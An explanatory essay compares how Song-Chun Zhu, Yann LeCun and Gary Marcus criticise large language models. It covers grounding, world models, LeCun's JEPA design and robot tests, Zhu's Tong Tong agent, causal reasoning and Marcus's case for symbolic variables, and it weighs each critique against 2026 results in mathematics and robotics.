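# How Song-Chun Zhu's critique of large language models compares with Yann LeCun's and Gary Marcus's

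## Three critics and their shared case against large language models

Song-Chun Zhu, Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus are prominent critics of large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. They usually train it further with feedback and rewards so that it answers questions and follows instructions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are all built on LLMs. The three critics accept that such systems are useful, but deny that the same method, at any size, will lead to general intelligence, meaning a machine with the full range of human abilities.

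Zhu comes from computer vision and statistics. He earned his doctorate at Harvard, taught for many years at the University of California, Los Angeles, and returned to China in 2020, where he directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. The institute is developing an agent called Tong Tong, which is meant to set its own tasks instead of waiting for instructions.

LeCun is one of the founders of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. In the late 1980s he built the convolutional neural network. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that this design still powers phone cameras and medical scans. He shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. In late 2025, after 12 years at Meta, he left to found AMI Labs, which has raised about $1 billion to build systems that predict events in the physical world.

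Marcus is a cognitive scientist who studied how children learn language and is an emeritus professor at New York University. He sold a machine-learning company to Uber in 2016. He is now best known for his writing, especially the newsletter *Marcus on AI*. He favours combining neural networks with explicit symbols and rules.

Zhu, LeCun and Marcus disagree with the industry about scaling, which means improving a model by adding parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), training data and computing power. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI found that a language model's prediction error falls smoothly, roughly as a power law, as each of these grows. That finding is about predicting text, and all three critics reject the further claim that enough scaling yields artificial general intelligence (AGI).

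AGI usually means AI that can handle the full range of tasks people can. Zhu's definition is stricter. In a July 2026 interview with Xiaojing for Tencent Tech, *朱松纯：中国AI产业，不要被“马斯克信仰”带偏* (晓静, 2026), he said that an AGI must handle unlimited tasks, generate its own tasks and act from internal values. LeCun told Gamble in *AI for the Real World* that he dislikes the term AGI and prefers "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence".

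### Fluency mistaken for understanding

*Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (2025), by Hannas, Chang and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found that Chinese scientists' objections closely resemble Western ones. Zhu, for example, shares LeCun's and Marcus's view that people infer understanding from fluent language, when the fluency comes from statistical patterns in text. All three think that more text and bigger networks make the models more fluent without bringing them closer to understanding.

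LeCun put the first half bluntly in an April 2026 lecture, saying that LLMs "fool us into thinking they are smart because they manipulate language" (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). He supports the second half with a calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. Each eye has roughly a million optic nerve fibres, and each fibre carries about one byte per second. The child has therefore received about 10<sup>14</sup> bytes of visual data, the same order of magnitude as all the text used to train an LLM, which would take a person some 400,000 years to read. He told Gamble that training on text alone will therefore never produce human-level AI.

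LeCun's arithmetic is correct, but it shows only that the child and the model receive similar amounts of raw data. His argument depends on the child's data being of a better kind, which the arithmetic doesn't show. Each byte from the optic nerve also repeats much of the previous one, and children born blind become intelligent without any of this data.

Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve…*, reported on a study that LeCun and Randall Balestriero put online on 29 October. In it, a small model with well-chosen data formed a better picture of the world than an LLM 660 times larger. If that generalises, making a model larger is a poor way to improve its internal picture of the world, though a large model might still form a good one.

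In *Math is hard* (2023), Marcus based his case on arithmetic. He discussed a paper on a two-billion-parameter model that was trained on 50 million arithmetic examples and presented as able to calculate without a calculator. The model still got many long multiplications wrong. A child who has learned the procedure can apply it to numbers of any length, but this model seemed to have learned an approximation that became less accurate as the numbers grew. In his subtitle, Marcus extended the point to LLMs in general, writing that however much data they get, "they still don't truly understand multiplication".

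Zhu's favourite illustration goes back to a long Chinese essay of 2017. A parrot repeats phrases without knowing what they refer to. A city crow, filmed in Japan, drops nuts on the road for cars to crack, and learns to do it at a pedestrian crossing, where it can collect the food safely once the traffic stops. Nobody gave the crow millions of labelled examples. It worked out from a few observations how nuts, cars and traffic lights affect one another, and it did so because it was hungry. Zhu wants AI on the crow's pattern, and he puts LLMs with the parrot. (The crow does start with a brain that evolution took millions of years to shape, so its data are less small than they look.)

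### The brain in a vat

*Brain in a Vat* (Ma, Zhang and Zhu, 2023) presents the philosophical version of Zhu's case. It starts from a thought experiment by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, in which someone removes a brain from its body, keeps it alive with nutrients and wires it to a supercomputer. The computer sends the brain signals that perfectly imitate ordinary life, so the person still has the experience of eating, working and talking.

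Putnam asked what such a person's words would mean. Suppose the person thinks "I am a brain in a vat". The words "brain" and "vat" don't refer to actual brains and vats, however correctly the person uses them, because they have only ever been connected to the computer's signals. They lack grounding, the link between a word and the thing in the world that it stands for.

Ma and colleagues then put the LLM in the place of the brain. Developers train it to model which tokens follow which in a mass of text, so it learns how words relate to other words but has no contact with the things those words refer to. Ma and colleagues infer that its output stays "confined within the training data" and that it cannot connect symbols to real entities. They argue that it seems to understand because readers supply the meaning, just as people can find sense, even philosophy, in Noam Chomsky's deliberately nonsensical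 sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously".

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad had compared ungrounded language to a merry-go-round on which symbols lead only to more symbols. In a small experiment, Ma and colleagues started a conversation between two GPT-4 sessions with the remark "It is hot today." After some advice about sunscreen and ice cream, the sessions began to thank each other and wish each other a good day, and they were still doing so five rounds later. Ma and colleagues take this as consistent with the theory that ungrounded dialogue must end in a loop.

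This is weak support because it comes from one conversation with one opening line. A more mundane explanation is that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to be a polite assistant, and two polite assistants with no task have little to do except say goodbye. Humans in that position would also thank each other, but they would presumably then end the conversation.

The main argument is harder to dismiss, but another of Putnam's claims exposes a weak point in it. He held that a person who can't tell an elm from a beech can still refer to elms, because other speakers in the community can tell them apart. An LLM's training text comes from people who have handled the things they write about, so perhaps its words get their reference from those people in the same way. Whether a machine belongs to a linguistic community in the required sense is an open question in philosophy that exam scores can't settle. Many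 current models also train on images, which weakens the premise that they are trained only on text.

### Mathematics as a test

Ma and colleagues supported their philosophical arguments with exam results. GPT-4 did very well on the American bar exam and on verbal tests, but badly on questions that needed several steps of reasoning. On mathematics problems from JEE Advanced, the entrance exam for India's leading engineering institutes, it scored about 23%, or 28% when it wrote out its steps. Guessing would have earned about 10%. They suspected that the model had used a cramming strategy, memorising by repetition without learning to reason.

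They also gave it Problem 2 of the 2022 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. It asks for every function *f* from the positive real numbers to the positive real numbers such that, for each *x*, exactly one *y* satisfies

*x f*(*y*) + *y f*(*x*) ≤ 2.

GPT-4 gave the right answer, *f*(*x*) = 1/*x*, with a wrong proof. According to the proof, the single *y* must make the two sides exactly equal, because otherwise a slightly different *y* would also be a solution. That step requires *f* to be continuous, which isn't given in the problem, and later steps were worse. Ma and colleagues interpreted the whole proof as a guess written in the form of a proof.

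Three years later, AI systems are better at mathematics. AFP reported in July 2026 that systems from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, had earned perfect scores at that year's Olympiad. On 8 September OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had solved a Millennium Prize problem by finding a singularity in the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Quanta Magazine notes that the proof has passed a check in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. In November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. That proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that independent mathematicians had confirmed it with several proof-checkers.

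Cramming cannot explain this, because nobody can memorise the proof of an open problem. The claim that an LLM's output is confined to its training data also fails, at least in any sense strong enough to matter. The merry-go-round argument has a problem too, because the Navier–Stokes agents worked for 88 hours, according to Live Science, and produced a theorem. Either ungrounded systems can sustain a long and productive exchange, or feedback from a proof-checker counts as a kind of grounding, in which case a machine can get some grounding without a body.

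This does not affect the claim about reference. Putnam's argument does not imply that the brain in the vat would be bad at mathematics. Such a brain could prove theorems as well as anyone, since numbers are not physical objects that people encounter. For the same reason, the failures of 2023 were never evidence for the grounding argument, though Ma and colleagues presented the two together.

It is less clear whether the critics were right about scaling. Since GPT-4, developers have added reward-based training, tools, proof-checkers and large teams of agents, so a critic can fairly say that scaling alone did not produce the systems of 2026. But the critics also told the industry that its approach was wrong, and these systems came from developing that approach further. If every successful addition counts as a departure from LLMs, the prediction that LLMs will fail becomes very hard to test.

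In spring 2026, before the autumn proofs, LeCun told Gamble, whose investment fund backs AMI Labs, that he does believe in language models for coding and mathematics, because there "the mere manipulation of symbols" is the substrate of reasoning. He thinks they will never achieve everyday common sense or planning. This position is coherent, and the new proofs fit it. They fit less well with his remark in the same conversation that LLMs cannot really search for an answer. A team of agents that tries thousands of approaches and discards the failures is searching by any ordinary standard, even if each model produces one token at a time.

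Zhu's most recent statements, from July, also predate the proofs. When Xiaojing asked whether being valuable to industry and leading to AGI were separate questions, he said that of course they were. In his view, LLMs help with conversation, writing and code, but that doesn't make them AGI or show that more parameters, data and computing power will. Earlier he had compared the difference to climbing Everest and going to the Moon, since a climber does get higher but can't reach the Moon by climbing. The distinction is sound, and it means that most commercial successes don't count against his view. But he went on to repeat the cramming explanation, about seven weeks before the Navier–Stokes announcement, comparing scaling to a student who receives piles of exam papers in advance and gains no general ability from them.

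Of the three, Marcus has answered the new results most directly. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), he called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that it signals AGI, because Alpöge had guided the work for months and because a machine can check every answer in mathematics, unlike in medicine or business. The second reason is stronger, since human guidance explains less of what OpenAI released in October. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company had given a model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, and that the model solved or made progress on 372. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) wrote that the release might be a step toward AGI or might have "no generality whatsoever" outside a verifiable domain, and that OpenAI had said too little for anyone to tell.

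### The narrative and the bubble

The three also think that the industry has put far too much money and attention into LLMs. They blame different things.

Zhu's explanation is geopolitical. In a speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference on 19 July 2026, available in Chinese as Zhu (朱, 2026), *朱松纯两万字演讲*, he said that Silicon Valley, Wall Street and Washington act together. Technology companies need funding, investors need a growth story, and the US government needs a strategic project to answer China's rise. In his view, the race to AGI serves all three and draws the world's capital and talent to America. He argued that Washington tolerates the bubble because data centres, power lines and engineers will stay in the country after it bursts, much as the fibre-optic cables of the 1990s outlasted the dot-com crash.

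Zhu named three misjudgements that businesses have used to attract investment. The first is that LLMs already are AGI, or nearly so. The second is the scaling law, which people cited when asking for a million graphics processors and then ten million. The third is that AI may exterminate humanity. He called this largely marketing, because calling a product dangerous also implies that it is powerful. His example was Anthropic, which withheld a model from the public as too risky and then prepared to sell shares. He also blamed Chinese conferences and media for importing and amplifying the American story.

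Parts of this are plausible but hard to prove. A bubble would leave useful infrastructure behind, but that doesn't show that anyone in Washington planned it. Anthropic did go public in November, in the largest offering on record according to the Associated Press, but the timing doesn't show whether fear raised the price. LeCun also thinks the talk of extinction is baseless, but he told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that it is "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine".

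LeCun objects to the industry's herd behaviour. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026) quotes him describing Silicon Valley as stuck in "a trench that everybody is digging", where no company dares to leave LLMs for fear of falling behind. Herd behaviour is also part of his account of Meta, which in 2025 turned its AI work toward catching up on LLMs. *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in June, while raising $1 billion for his own alternative, he warned of a "big bubble explosion" unless the laboratories raise their prices. Marcus makes the plainest complaint, that current AI is not trustworthy enough for many uses and, as he wrote in his essay on the Riemann proof, not profitable enough to justify what investors have spent.

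All of this has little bearing on whether LLMs can become generally intelligent. Investors lost fortunes on internet companies in 2000, but the technology still worked. Xiaojing observed that both sides of the dispute have interests at stake and that Tong Tong is not yet commercially proven.

When the US government made Anthropic suspend foreign access to its strongest models in June 2026, Zhu and LeCun both took it as a warning against depending on American AI. Zhu wants a Chinese technology stack and a Chinese account of what AGI is. LeCun supports a plan for many countries to train a shared open model without handing over their data.

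Marcus and LeCun also dispute who deserves credit. Marcus has complained for years that LeCun dismissed his criticisms and later adopted them as his own. LeCun told ZDNET in 2022 that Marcus was a psychologist who had never contributed anything to AI. LeCun dates his own search for an alternative back more than 15 years, and told Gamble that the first ten were essentially a failure. He spent those years working on video prediction, which shows that he was dissatisfied early with one kind of prediction. That isn't quite the same as having criticised language models early, so the dates don't settle who was first.

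Zhu has kept out of that quarrel. There is no known direct exchange between him and either LeCun or Marcus, so any comparison has to rest on each man's writing and talks for his own audience.

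## World models and learning by acting

Zhu, LeCun and Marcus all say that LLMs lack a world model, an internal representation of how the world works that lets a system predict what will happen next, including the effects of its own actions. They mean different things by the term. Suppose a full cup of coffee is near the edge of a table. LeCun wants a system that can predict what will happen if someone pushes the cup. Marcus wants one that keeps a record of the cup, its contents and its place on the table, and corrects the record when something changes. Zhu wants a system that also knows what a cup is for, so that it can guess why someone is reaching for it.

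### Three designs

LeCun's definition is the simplest. In his lecture at Brown University he described a system that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action, and predicts the resulting state. The input is mostly video and other sensor data. The system learns which features of a scene to keep, and stores them as a long list of numbers. The advantage is that nobody has to label the data, but it's hard to tell what the numbers stand for. If the system has learned to ignore cracks in cups, its predictions about a cracked cup will be wrong, and nobody can simply read the reason off the numbers.

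Marcus wants explicit records of entities, their properties and the relations between them, which the system updates as things happen. The input can be text or video. In chess, one of his examples, an ordinary program stores the position of every piece and changes it after each move, so it never loses track of the board. In 2025 Marcus pointed out that LLMs could recite the rules and still attempt illegal moves. Explicit records are easy to inspect and correct, but something has to create them first. That is harder for a kitchen than for a chessboard, which is already divided into pieces and squares. In earlier decades programmers wrote such records by hand, and the resulting systems often failed in cases the programmers had not planned for.

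Zhu's world model contains the most of the three. Ma and colleagues describe a model that combines grounded representations of objects with physical laws and social norms. They compare it to LEGO, with objects as the bricks and laws as the ways they fit together. Zhu has long called functions and intentions the "dark matter" of vision, because they explain what people do in a picture but don't appear in its pixels. A system with this kind of world model has to infer them from what it sees and from what happens when it acts. It can go wrong in more places than LeCun's, because a person's reason for reaching across a table leaves less evidence than a falling cup does.

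### How JEPA works

LeCun's design is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. He explained the reasoning behind it in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with the Google executive James Manyika. Predicting the next word works because the number of words is limited, so a model can give each one a probability. Nobody knows how to do that for every possible frame of video. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* gives his example of a dropped bottle. Anyone can predict that it will fall and perhaps splash, but not where each droplet will go. A network that has to predict every pixel produces a blurry average.

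JEPA predicts a summary of the next scene instead. A network called the encoder, *E*, turns the present scene, *x*, into a list of numbers, *E*(*x*), known as a representation. It does the same with the scene that follows, *y*. A second network, the predictor *P*, receives *E*(*x*) and the action *a* that came between the two scenes, and has to guess *E*(*y*). Training adjusts the networks to reduce the error,

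‖*P*(*E*(*x*), *a*) − *E*(*y*)‖,

where the bars stand for the distance between two lists of numbers. Since training also shapes the encoder, the system can lower its error by leaving the droplets out of the representation.

The system can also make perfect predictions without learning anything, if the encoder gives the same numbers for every scene. LeCun calls this collapse. In *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), the slides of a lecture at Harvard, he recommended extra penalties that force the representation to carry as much information about the scene as possible. Another remedy is to compute the target *E*(*y*) with a slowly updated copy of the encoder, and to stop the training signal from passing through that copy. The slides list one disadvantage of this method: "we don't completely understand why it works!"

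Once trained, the predictor can be used for planning. The system encodes the current scene and a picture of the goal, *g*. It then imagines many sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, and searches for the sequence that minimises

‖*P*(*E*(*x*), *a*<sub>1</sub>, …, *a*<sub>*T*</sub>) − *E*(*g*)‖.

The system carries out the first action, looks again and makes a new plan. (LeCun's full design adds further cost terms, some of them for safety.) The predictor's small errors add up with each step, so the further ahead the system plans, the less reliable its predictions become. The number of possible action sequences also grows exponentially with their length.

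### V-JEPA 2 on real robots

LeCun's group at Meta tested the idea in *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025). They first trained an encoder with about a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid patches of each clip and trained the network to predict the representation of the missing parts, using the slowly updated copy of the encoder to prevent collapse. They then froze the encoder and trained a smaller predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm and records of its movements. The recordings had no labels for the arm's task or whether it had succeeded.

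They tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that were not in the training data, running each task ten times in each laboratory. They compared it with Octo, a model that learns by imitating recorded robot movements and had trained on over a million of them. The table gives the average success rates.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
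| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

This is a good result for so little robot data, but the numbers are rough. V-JEPA 2 did better at picking up and placing a cup than at grasping one, although the longer task includes a grasp. That could be chance, or it could be because the researchers supplied pictures of two intermediate stages as well as the final goal for the longer task, in effect doing the long-range planning themselves. They also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

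A second comparison supports LeCun's argument against predicting video in full. Assran and colleagues used Cosmos, a video-generating model from Nvidia, to plan in the same way. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2, and never completed a pick-and-place task.

AMI Labs' public evidence from 2026 is thinner and includes no robot trial comparable to those of 2025. LeCun said in July that the lab's video models can already detect impossible events on screen, according to The Next Web. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reported that preprints from his circle in late May supported JEPA's training target and found that current models remain brittle. The evidence also includes the October study with Balestriero, in which a small model beat a far larger LLM. In July an AMI Labs speaker at the machine-learning conference ICML argued that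 JEPA has structural advantages over models that generate video, as 雷峰网's *AMI Labs 冯雁：AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺* reports.

### Knowing a cup

Zhu's main disagreement with LeCun is about how a system gets its world model. Ma and colleagues take their motto from the Ming dynasty philosopher Wang Yangming: "Those who 'know' but do not act simply do not yet know." Wang was mostly talking about morality. In his view, someone who can define respect for parents but treats them badly doesn't know what respect is. Ma and colleagues extend the idea to ordinary objects.

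Ma and colleagues ask how a baby learns what a cup is. Cups have in common mostly that people drink from them. Shape isn't enough to identify one, since some small round containers are bowls or dustbins, and many teacups have no handle. A child who plays with a cup feels its weight and the warmth of its contents, and finds that drinking from it relieves thirst. Psychologists call the uses an object offers its affordances, and Ma and colleagues argue that a system can't fully grasp the concept of a cup without them. They concede that an LLM may be able to explain how to use a cup as a plant pot, but they attribute this to a large store of existing concepts and expect the model to do badly with new ones.

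The example shows that shape isn't enough to define a cup, but it is less clear that the learner has to drink from one. A child can learn what a parachute is for without jumping out of a plane, and LeCun would presumably say that a system could learn a good deal about cups by watching people drink. Assran and colleagues describe their aim as learning to act "largely by observation", and they used about 16,000 hours of video for every hour of robot movement. The robot data was still necessary, because before training on it V-JEPA 2 could fill in missing parts of a video but couldn't predict what a movement of the arm would cause.

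Of the three, Marcus gives the least importance to having a body. In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020) he set out four steps towards robust AI: hybrid architectures that combine neural networks with symbols, large-scale knowledge, reasoning, and models of the kind described above. Having a body isn't one of the steps. A system could keep a correct record of a chess game or a short story without touching anything. Robots matter to him as a test, because a home robot that loses track of its surroundings is dangerous, but his programme gives no reason to think that a machine needs a body to understand.

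### How much a child sees

LeCun's comparison between a four-year-old and an LLM has changed considerably. In his 2024 slides he assumed 16,000 waking hours, 2 million optic nerve fibres and 10 bytes per second for each fibre:

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 × 10 ≈ 1.15 × 10<sup>15</sup> bytes.

An LLM of that time trained on about 10<sup>13</sup> tokens of two bytes each, or 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> bytes. LeCun concluded that the child had seen 50 times more data than the LLM. In his 2026 version, the two amounts are about equal. His figure for text had grown fivefold, but most of the child's lead disappeared because he cut the assumed rate per optic nerve fibre from ten bytes to one.

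The change hardly weakens his argument, which rests on the kind of data. V-JEPA 2 is a bigger problem for it. The model was trained on a million hours of video, about 60 times as many hours as a four-year-old has been awake, and it still dropped or missed a cup in a third of its attempts to grasp one. The video had a much lower resolution than the eye, and the network is tiny compared with a brain, but a lot of the right kind of data has not yet been enough. Zhu offers one possible reason, which is that a child sees the results of her own movements, while the internet video used to train a network mostly shows the results of other people's.

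In IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, LeCun responds to the case of blind children by saying that they get their data through touch. This saves his argument but moves it closer to Zhu's view, since a child has to reach for most things to touch them. A reader commenting on the LessWrong forum post *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* suggests adding deafblind people to the comparison and counting the images that current models train on as well as their text. Both changes would weaken the contrast between a child who sees and a machine that only reads.

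LeCun concludes from how children learn that LLMs have the wrong data, while Zhu concludes that the right architecture would need very little data. Zhu's slogan is "small data, big task", meaning that a system should learn many tasks from a few examples, and he contrasts it with the industry's "big data, small task". Language allows a cleaner comparison than vision because children and LLMs both learn from words. The essay *AI Learning Efficiency* calculates that a child who heard 100 words a minute for 12 hours a day would have heard about 105 million by the age of four, and calls that figure a wild overestimate. The LLM in LeCun's slides had trained on some 7.5 trillion words, about 70,000 times as many.

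Blind children learn to talk too, so LeCun couldn't fully explain the difference by pointing to what the child sees. Something about how the child is built or how she learns must matter a lot. That favours Zhu's diagnosis, but it doesn't show that anyone knows how to build the architecture he has in mind.

In July 2026 Zhu listed "world models" among the fashions the industry takes up one after another. Three years earlier, he and his co-authors named a world model as one of four characteristics of general intelligence. Presumably he still thinks a machine needs one and objects to companies applying the label to whatever they sell.

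### Orbits without gravity

LeCun likes to use the planets to explain what makes a good representation. Seen from Earth, some planets appear to move backwards at times, which is very hard to explain without placing the Sun at the centre. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) used the planets to test whether a network that learns to predict accurately also learns the law behind what it predicts.

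They trained a transformer, the type of network behind LLMs, on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It had 109 million parameters, and its training data contained no text. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, explaining more than 99.99% of the variation. Vafa and colleagues then trained it further, on a small sample of the forces acting on the planets. If the network had worked out Newtonian mechanics, this should have been easy, because the force depends only on the two masses and the distance *r* between them:

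*F* ∝ *m*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>2</sub> / *r*<sup>2</sup>.

The network predicted forces poorly. When Vafa and colleagues searched for the formula that best described its predictions, they got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, and none made physical sense. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*<sub>1</sub>)), which does not depend on distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

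They found something similar with the board game Othello. Networks trained on lists of moves nearly always proposed legal ones. But when the researchers trained them to reconstruct the board, the networks often got pieces wrong in ways that left the set of legal moves unchanged. They had kept just enough of the board to predict the next move. This is close to Marcus's claim that LLMs can produce the right output without keeping a proper record of the situation.

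Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, showed that much of the failure in the planetary test came from details of the design. Vafa's group had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token, so the network started training with no information that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. The network then learned to fit ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler had done. When they also limited it to the most recent positions, it began to represent Newton's forces. Without a long history, the network could no longer fit a curve to the orbit, but in Newtonian mechanics the last two positions are enough to determine the next.

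Transformers can therefore learn the law of gravity by prediction, so the 2025 result doesn't reveal a limit of the architecture. But the researchers had to give the network hints about space and time that it had not learned from 20 billion tokens of data. The first change lends some support to LeCun, who has long objected to splitting a continuous world into tokens.

### Language models with bodies

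Robots provide a more practical test. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) put LLMs in control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice episodes and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

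GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor. But across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher in 90 attempts, and no model finished an episode with any laundry in the washing machine. In his 2024 slides, LeCun had used nearly the same dishwasher task to show how far AI was from human ability, noting that any ten-year-old can learn to clear a table and fill the dishwasher in minutes.

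Results on real robots suggest the same. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) describes tests in which the robotics company XDOF had models control a two-armed robot on 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It was also the first model to tie a knot or unfold a T-shirt; earlier systems had failed at the T-shirt 143 times. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks LLMs first and second on an index that combines several robot benchmarks, ahead of every model designed specifically to control robots. The LLMs are still slow, and most of the real-robot tasks remain unsolved.

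An LLM controlling a robot may rely heavily on another system to handle the movement. In tests of earlier models, Anthropic found that they mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that could already move the robot. Success on a task also doesn't prove that the system has a world model, as the orbits example shows. It might succeed by using rules of thumb, although that is harder in new rooms and layouts.

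Even so, these results count against all three critics, especially Zhu and LeCun. Ma and colleagues wrote in 2023 that models which compress text "do not know how to act in novel scenarios". Three years later the best of these models, with added training on images and rewards, succeeded in most of the new scenes that Artificial Analysis gave it, and the next two succeeded in about four out of ten. LeCun can still point to the dishwasher, but it would be risky to rest a theory on that when success rates are doubling in two months.

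### Tong Tong

Zhu's evidence is Tong Tong, an agent that his institute presents as a small girl living in a simulated home. In the institute's launch video in January 2024, she straightened a crooked picture and fetched a towel to wipe up spilt milk without being told to, because her designers had given her a preference for tidiness. The institute compared her first version to a child of three or four, and the second, in 2025, to a child of five or six.

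The institute made both comparisons itself, and Zhu's group also designed the Tong Test, its proposed evaluation for such agents. A demonstration can show that Tong Tong sometimes chooses a sensible task on her own, which most LLMs didn't do in 2024, but not that she has the abilities of a six-year-old, who can also lie, make friends and explain the rules of a game she has just invented. Supporting that claim would require outsiders to test Tong Tong in situations her designers hadn't prepared, as Artificial Analysis did with the LLMs.

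Ma and colleagues, who compared LLMs to a brain in a vat, proposed that agents learn in a realistic virtual world. But the brain in the vat lives in a realistic virtual world too. If its word "cup" doesn't refer to real cups, then neither does Tong Tong's, however many simulated cups she has picked up. Zhu could answer that the agent will only start in simulation and will later move into a robot. In that case the grounding would come from the robot, and an LLM that controls a robot could be grounded in the same way.

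## Causes, symbols and built-in knowledge

A robot can change one thing and see what else changes, which a system trained only on text or video can't do. Zhu, LeCun and Marcus all think a machine needs to know what causes what, and all doubt that it can learn this by predicting the next word. They disagree about how much must be built in before the machine starts learning.

### Predicting and intervening

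Suppose a hospital has 100 patients with a mild form of an illness and 100 with a severe form. Doctors give a drug to 80 of the severe cases but 20 of the mild ones.

| Recoveries | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 18 of 20 (90%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| Severe cases | 32 of 80 (40%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| All patients | 50 of 100 (50%) | 68 of 100 (68%) |

The drug helps both groups, yet the patients who took it recovered less often, because most of them were sicker to begin with. A system that learns from the bottom row will make accurate predictions about patients in this hospital. If the doctors then use it to decide whom to treat, they will withhold a drug that works.

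The computer scientist Judea Pearl marks the difference with a *do* operator. *P*(recovery | drug) is the chance of recovery among patients who happened to get the drug, which is 50%. *P*(recovery | *do*(drug)) is the chance if doctors gave it to everyone:

½ × 90% + ½ × 40% = 65%.

If they gave it to nobody, the figure would be ½ × 80% + ½ × 20% = 50%. Working this out requires knowing that severity affected both the treatment and the outcome.

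Correlations often aren't enough to determine what causes what. If *A* affects *B* and *B* affects *C*, the correlations look the same as if *C* affected *B* and *B* affected *A*, or as if *B* affected both. In *Dark, Beyond Deep*, Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2020) note that most methods can narrow the possibilities to a group like this one but can't determine which one is correct. An intervention can distinguish them by changing *B* and observing whether *A*, *C* or both respond.

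LLMs can learn more than correlations, though. Their training text includes drug trial results and advice about hot stoves, so they can learn from other people's interventions. The critics make a better argument when they distinguish repeating known causes from working out new ones.

### Doors, switches and fluents

*Dark, Beyond Deep* is the fullest account of causality from Song-Chun Zhu's group. (He is its last author; the first author, Yixin Zhu, is a different person.) It lists five things that computer vision was missing: functionality, physics, intent, causality and utility. Causality is the basis of the other four. To use a kettle, an agent has to know what tipping it will do. To guess why someone is walking towards a vending machine, it has to know what thirst makes people do.

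The group describes a scene through its fluents, a term that goes back to Isaac Newton. A fluent is a state that can change, such as whether a cup is full or a door is locked. Actions change fluents, and the change often defines the action. Opening a door with a hand looks quite different on video from opening it with an elbow or a hip, but in each case the door goes from closed to open.

Amy Fire and Song-Chun Zhu built a system that learned such links from videos of doors, lights and computer screens. At each step, it added the cause that would best reconcile its model with the video. The links it scored highest matched the ones people saw. It also needed a category for no action, since a screen goes dark by itself when the screensaver starts. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the system could still mistake something that accompanies a cause for the cause itself, because it learned only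 from observation.

They want future systems to represent causal structure explicitly but to consider fewer possible structures than statisticians do. Three variables allow 25 causal networks, and ten allow about 4 × 10<sup>18</sup>, too many for any learner to consider. A humanlike system would consider only those that seem reasonable given what it already knows, and would keep testing them by acting. In the video system, the researchers supplied the framework of actions and fluents, and the system learned which actions changed which fluents.

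### Rules with variables

Marcus starts from a simpler failure. In the 1990s he trained small neural networks to copy binary numbers, using only even ones, which end in 0. Given 1111, a network would output 1110, because it had learned from its training examples that the last digit is always 0. People given the same examples see the rule *f*(*x*) = *x*, and a program with a variable *x* will copy any number. In a 1999 experiment, Marcus and his colleagues found that seven-month-old infants could recognise the pattern in "la ta ta" when they heard it again in new syllables.

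In *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus argues that causal knowledge needs variables too. If a bottle of liquid breaks, some of the liquid will probably escape, and this holds for any bottle and any liquid. GPT-2, an LLM from 2019, continued a sentence about breaking a glass bottle of water by writing that the water would "probably roll".

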